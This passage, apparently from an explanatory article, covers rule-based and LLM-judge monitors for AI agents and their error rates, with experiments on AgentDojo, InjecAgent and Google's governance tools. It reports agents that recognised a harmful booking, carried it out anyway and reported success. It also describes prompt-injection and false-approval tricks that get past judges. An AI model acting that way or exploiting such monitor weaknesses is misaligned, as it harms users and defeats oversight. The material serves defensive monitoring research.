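|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Qwen, reasoning off | 70.9–91.6% | 7.4–22.0% | 93.1–99.6% |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, reasoning on | 17.5–51.9% | 1.1–6.4% | 91.8–98.0% |
| Claude and GPT | 0.0–3.6% | 0.0% | 24.2–83.6% |

The Claude and GPT models avoided nearly all the harm, but partly by leaving harmless work undone. Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful booking and completed 78.4% of the harmless twins. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort completed the fewest, 24.2%, more because it usually ran out of steps than because it was cautious.

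The other models opened the page with the fact about the person in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led there, so missed pages don't explain their failures. When Zhou and colleagues questioned models about the same pages with reasoning on, the models answered that the booking should stop in 90–97% of harmful cases. Most of the harmful bookings these models made were ones they had rejected when asked. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning in over 80% of its harmful runs, then confirmed the booking and reported success. An agent that can recognise a harm may still cause it, which is a good reason for a company to want a rule outside the model.

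### Which rule could have named the conflict?

A plain list can't express this conflict without banning hot tubs or banning bookings for Mei. Rules about the order of events don't help either, because the agent can take the same steps in the harmful run and in its twin. Labels permit the booking, since Mei's details may flow into Mei's own appointment, and the agent needs access to both pages. The rule has to compare two values:

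```
Deny(book, S, P) :- WaterTemp(S, T), MaxWaterTemp(P, M), T > M.
```

In English, the rule is to refuse to book session *S* for person *P* if the water is hotter than *P*'s limit. It blocks the session at 40 °C and permits the one at 32 °C. The program that scores SEAM's runs uses the same kind of condition for every scenario, so all 150 conflicts can be written as rules once somebody has thought of them.

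Rules of this sort work well where the models did worst, in scenarios that required an agent to keep track of the current state or version of something, such as a changed booking. Harmful bookings in these scenarios averaged 89% with reasoning off and 49% with it on. A monitor can reliably look up the current version in the database.

But the monitor needs both temperatures as data. In SEAM, the agent gets them from screenshots, and a real client record might contain a note like "no hot baths, see midwife's letter". The booking site is therefore a better place for the rule than the agent's tool calls, at least if its staff enter such limits in a separate field.

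It is harder to write rules for harms the author hasn't foreseen. An author who hasn't thought of hot tubs could require approval for any booking when the client's record contains a health note. That would catch Mei's case, but it would also stop the harmless version, in which her record is the same. "Refuse any booking that conflicts with medical advice" would cover hot tubs, MRI scans for patients with pacemakers and conflicts nobody has listed, but something would still have to evaluate the semantic predicate "conflicts with", which is where the whole difficulty lies.

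### The harmful message

In the harmful message example, a colleague asks about a medicine and the assistant emails back "50 mg" when the right dose is 5 mg. Amer and colleagues prove a theorem for messages, too. If a recipient carries out exactly any program that a message describes, with unlimited time and memory, no guard can separate the messages that lead to harmful actions from the rest. They stress that the theorem isn't about persuading people. It doesn't apply here because a colleague is not such a recipient and emails have a maximum length. An exact guard for one reader in fixed circumstances therefore exists in principle, but nobody knows how to write it.

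Whether the mail harms the colleague also depends on what would have happened without it. If the colleague would otherwise have read the correct dose on the packet, the mail leaves them worse off. If the monitor blocks a correct answer, the colleague may guess, and then the refusal contributes to the harm. Amer and colleagues argue more generally that a guard that blocks more outputs is not automatically safer, because a blocked text may contain a warning or a remedy.

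A rule like the one for the hot tub can cover part of the problem. The company could give the assistant a separate tool for doses, with the medicine, the amount and the patient as arguments, and refuse any amount above the patient's maximum. The assistant could still write "take ten of the tablets" in an ordinary email, so this works only if the company also keeps medical advice out of ordinary email.

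Amer and colleagues note that a monitor can again be exact after the message has arrived if the violation is a later action by the recipient and the monitor observes that action. If the colleague who received the message orders the medicine through the hospital's system, the system can reject an order for 50 mg without interpreting any advice. It can't intervene if the colleague already has the tablets at home.

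## Rules that ask a model to judge meaning

No comparison of values can capture every case of "conflicts with medical advice", but a language model can usually recognise such a conflict. A monitor can therefore combine a formal rule with a judge, a model that evaluates the parts of the rule that depend on meaning. The combination covers more harms than a formal rule alone, but its protection depends on how often the judge is right.

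### One judged condition in a formal rule

One of the policies for Ray's email and payments assistant is never to email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. In Datalog, it might look like this:

```
Deny(send, R, M) :- PersonalData(M), not Approved(R).
```

In English, the rule is to refuse to send message *M* to recipient *R* if *M* contains personal data and *R* isn't on the list. The monitor checks the list itself and asks the judge model whether *M* contains personal data. A text pattern could find phone numbers, but it would miss "our receptionist is off for chemotherapy", which identifies someone and reveals an illness.

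The rest of the policy can treat the judge's answer like any other fact, so a single judged condition works with every kind of memory. If the judge decides whether a message contains personal data, a counter can limit the assistant to 20 such messages a day, and a temporal formula can require the customer's consent before the first one.

Ray's theorem about which policies a monitor can enforce assumes that such answers are correct. A real judge can make mistakes, so the monitor guarantees only that it never sends an unapproved recipient a message that the judge has classified as personal data. If the judge overlooks the chemotherapy, the monitor sends the message even though it applies the rule correctly. The judge's mistakes don't matter for approved recipients, because the rule permits those messages either way. They also don't affect rules that don't use the judge, such as a spending cap.

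### Misses and false blocks

Ray's judges rate how likely an action is to violate a policy, from 0 to 100, and the monitor blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violations that the monitor allows, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it refuses. Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false blocks. On InjecAgent, one judge with 7 billion parameters gave these averages at three settings:

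| | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 2% | 13% | 25% |
| Acceptable requests blocked | 94% | 39% | 5% |

Plotting such pairs for every threshold gives a trade-off curve, called an ROC curve. For any given information about an action, there is a best possible curve. The rule that achieves it divides how common the evidence is among violations by how common it is among acceptable actions, then blocks the actions with the highest ratios first until the miss rate is low enough. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, any other rule with the same miss rate has at least as many false blocks.

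Ray concludes that no wrapper using the same information can beat this curve. If a program sees only the judge's score, more elaborate processing can't make it better than the best rule based on that score. A second judge can help because it supplies a new score. In one of Ray's checks, averaging three judges' scores gave slightly better discrimination than the best judge alone, but the test was too small to establish a real improvement.

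More context can also help, if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and identical text. In one case of each pair, the instruction to make the call came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than 50% at picking the unauthorised case. With the context included, a judge with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7%, one with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

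### How well judges discriminate

A common summary of the trade-off curve is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, and their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models weren't consistently better.

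These figures probably understate what a judge could do in practice. The items were short instructions rather than tool calls with their history, and some of the attack goals contain no sign that they came from an attacker. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.98 and one with 32 billion reached 0.998. Recent models may also do well on harder questions. When Zhou and colleagues asked models about the hazardous bookings with reasoning turned on, the answers corresponded to a miss rate of 3–10%.

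The AUC averages a judge's performance over all thresholds, but a company uses only one. Three of Ray's judges had AUCs of about 0.81 but differed visibly at low false-block rates, where a company would want to operate. A company that can tolerate 5% misses and 10% false blocks has to test whether a judge can meet both limits at the same threshold.

A model used as a judge also has to be tested on the rule it will apply. Llama Guard 3, which is trained to recognise harmful text, caught 85% of the violations in the set of 60 calls but only 54% of AgentDojo's attack goals, which can be polite requests to send money. Its false-block rates were 9% and 10% respectively.

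### Errors over a whole run

A small miss rate per action can become a large one per run. If a run contains *H* violating steps and the judge misses each with probability *b*, independently of the others, then:

```
chance of at least one miss = 1 - (1 - b)^H

b = 0.05, H = 10:   1 - 0.95^10 = about 0.40
```

A judge that catches 95% of violations would therefore miss at least one in about 40% of such runs. Most runs contain far fewer violations. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, the judge would miss at least one in about 5% of ten-step runs.

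The errors may not be independent, since a judge that misses one description of an illness may well miss the next. If the judge has a 5% chance of missing each violating step, the chance of at least one miss in ten such steps ranges from 5%, if it always misses all of them together, to 50%, if it never misses two in the same run. A company that doesn't know how the errors are related has to get the miss rate per step below 0.5% to be sure of keeping that chance below 5%.

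False blocks accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly refuses 10% of acceptable actions, and its errors are independent, about 65% of runs with ten acceptable actions will include at least one false block.

Ray describes a way to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target. The company collects *n* known violations and has the judge score them. It multiplies *n* + 1 by the target, rounds down to a whole number *k*, and uses the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is zero, there are too few examples to support any threshold, and the monitor has to block everything. A target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 examples, and a target of 0.5% needs at least 199.

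Ray's AgentDojo test used half of the 35 attack goals to set the threshold. That was too few for a 5% target, so the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. With a 10% target, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable items. More examples would allow a less cautious threshold. The method also assumes that future violations will resemble the collected ones. Attackers can break this assumption by manipulating the text a judge reads so that violations score lower than the ones used to set the threshold.

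### When blocking changes what the agent does

Ray shows that we can't calculate how well a monitor would have performed just by recording an agent without the monitor and scoring its actions. Suppose two assistants each propose mailing personal data to an outsider. If the monitor refuses, one gives up, while the other rewrites the message and tries again. If nothing blocks them, both send the first message and their records are identical, so we can't tell from the records which assistant the monitor would have to stop twice.

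A monitor can also benefit from remembering what it has blocked. In a two-step model of Ray's, a first proposal is a violation with probability 80% if its score is high and 20% if its score is low. If the monitor blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which gets the same score whatever the first one scored, but is a violation with probability 60% if the first scored high and 2% if it scored low. If the chance of an unsafe run must be kept to 5%, the best fixed threshold blocks an average of 1.14 acceptable proposals per run, while a monitor that remembers the first score needs to block only 0.55.

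Ray then ran an agent on AgentDojo with a judge checking each call before it took effect. Each condition had 949 episodes:

| | No judge | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but a monitor that blocked 78% of calls at random would also stop many. In the office workspace, where no attack succeeded even without a judge, the smaller judge blocked 85% of calls and cut completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction with the larger judge, which used a higher threshold, wasn't statistically significant across the four settings.

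Ray also compared the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without the judge. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 5 only when it was present. For the 7B judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a new failure. Some of these successes may be ordinary variation, since the agent's results also shifted a little when Ray repeated a condition unchanged.

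The judges in these runs were small open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the agent had 7 billion. Ray also tried a judge with 9 billion parameters in two of the settings, and it didn't significantly reduce attacks either. These runs are good evidence that a monitor needs live testing, but a much stronger judge might perform differently.

### Sapien's narrow questions

Sapien, Google's engine for policies written as regular expressions, uses a judge only for conditions that code can't check. Its policy generator has instructions to prefer ordinary code wherever possible. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise `notes.md` and email the summary to Alice. In outline, the policy is:

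```
read_file(path="notes.md")@notes .
send_email(to="alice@corp.com", body=PREDICATE(is_summary))

is_summary(body):
    verify_with_ai("Does this text summarise the document?",
                   notes, body)
```

The judge receives only the document, the proposed email and one yes-or-no question. Text planted elsewhere in the run therefore can't reach it, but the document itself might contain planted text.

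When the judge wrongly allows a call, the possible damage depends on the formal part of the policy, which the call must still satisfy. Under the rule about emailing Alice, the agent can still send only one email, only to her, and only after reading the notes. The rule about personal data offers less protection, because without the judged condition the assistant may email anything to anyone.

In Sapien's security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the judge answered "yes" to every question. The results therefore didn't depend on the judge and can't show how many of the remaining attacks a working judge would stop.

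The judges wrongly blocked some actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to update a "standing order" for rent, which the simulated bank had stored as a one-time payment. The judge took the request too literally and rejected the update.

### Google's rules in plain English

Google also sells a monitor whose rules are written entirely in ordinary language. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that the product was in preview in November 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, an administrator writes constraints in English, and a language model evaluates them at runtime without first translating them into a policy language. The model receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools, the constraints and the proposed calls. It allows or denies each call and gives a reason.

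By default, each call must comply with the constraints and fit what the user asked for. In an example from Google that Pogorelec describes, a finance team's agent has one constraint, which is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge permits an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When hidden text in a planning document tells the agent to delete some drafts, the second requirement blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

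The check on the user's request can stop harmful actions that no rule writer anticipated. It helps less when every step serves the request and the steps cause harm only in combination, as in the consent test by Pandey and colleagues.

The constraints that a model applies most reliably are often the ones that least need its judgment. Google Cloud's *Best practices* recommends writing constraints with exact limits and the names of tool parameters, and warns against words such as "reasonable" and "expensive". One recommended constraint limits cloud servers to two regions and 72 hours. A Cedar rule could express that and give the same result every time. A model is more useful for judging whether an email contains "unreleased quarterly results", because the term is fairly precise but the results could appear in many forms.

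A judge can be worse than a formal rule at catching a missing approval. Google's guidance includes a constraint against starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The judge denies the call if the conversation contains no approval, but allows it if the user writes that a manager has approved the budget. A false claim could therefore succeed, as it did in the simulated shop. A formal rule can check the company's records instead.

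A counter is also better for the running total, since a judge would have to find the earlier transfers in the conversation and add them up. But a judge may be the only one of these mechanisms that could catch the harmful message without a special tool or a list of doses. If it has information about the medicine, it can identify 50 mg as ten times the right dose. However, it could make the same mistake as the assistant, especially if both rely on the same model or the same faulty company file.

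Pogorelec quotes Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, as saying that the product's verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. Sehrawat recommends using the product alongside other controls and writing any facts that a constraint depends on, such as the date of an earnings announcement, into the agent's instructions. The judge doesn't evaluate responses that the agent's model streams piece by piece, so a company has to turn streaming off for the judge to evaluate every call.

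Sehrawat also advises companies to start in dry run mode. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that in this mode the monitor logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. A company can use the logs to find misses and false blocks and reword its constraints. But Ray's argument implies that the logs can't show how the agent will respond when its actions are actually blocked, so the company needs a second test with blocking turned on.

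### Rules over uncertain facts

A threshold discards information by turning the judge's score into a yes or no before the monitor applies the rule. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) instead keep the probabilities and use them to calculate the chance that an action violates the whole rule.

In the first example, an agent may not call an outside service if the call depends on any message about a confidential company. A classifier gives two earlier messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being about the company. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message would treat neither as being about the company and allow the call. But the chance that at least one is about the company is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 0.70. A monitor that applied the same threshold to this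 combined probability would block the call.

The same method can follow uncertain data through several steps, much as labels do. Suppose an agent runs a redaction tool on file *a*, adds the contents of file *b* and mails the result to a vendor. The policy and the estimates might look like this:

```
0.9 :: Sensitive(a).
0.2 :: Sensitive(b).
0.1 :: RedactionFails.

Sensitive(redacted) :- Sensitive(a), RedactionFails.
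Sensitive(mail)     :- Sensitive(redacted).
Sensitive(mail)     :- Sensitive(b).
```

The redacted file is sensitive only if *a* was sensitive and the tool failed. If the facts are independent, this has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the mail is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. But the tool might fail only when *a* is sensitive, which would raise 0.09 to 0.1. In the worst case, the redacted file and *b* are also never both sensitive, so the mail is sensitive with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks any mail with a risk of 30% or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation but send it if it assumed independence.

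The difference can be much larger. Suppose a redaction tool has a 10% chance of failure and an agent runs it twice. A tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk stays near 10%, whereas assuming independence would give 1%.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate the highest risk compatible with the estimates, however the errors are related. An exact calculation must consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra fact. They use a faster calculation that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs. They prove that its result is never below the true maximum, so the shortcut can add false blocks but no misses. In their tests, which included command-line agents, the method balanced security and completed work better than earlier approaches.

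The bound depends on the accuracy of the estimated failure rates. A company can estimate them by testing each tool on labelled examples and using a cautious upper limit. If a redaction tool never fails in 100 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't change these rates, for example because the classifier reads only trusted sources. That assumption excludes many of the emails and web pages that an office assistant handles.

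Worst-case probabilities also grow as a run gets longer, which is a milder form of label creep. If ten messages each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive can reach 50%, so the monitor may refuse to send a reply even though none of the messages looks suspicious. The method accepts information about how errors are related, and knowing that they are independent would lower this bound to about 40%.
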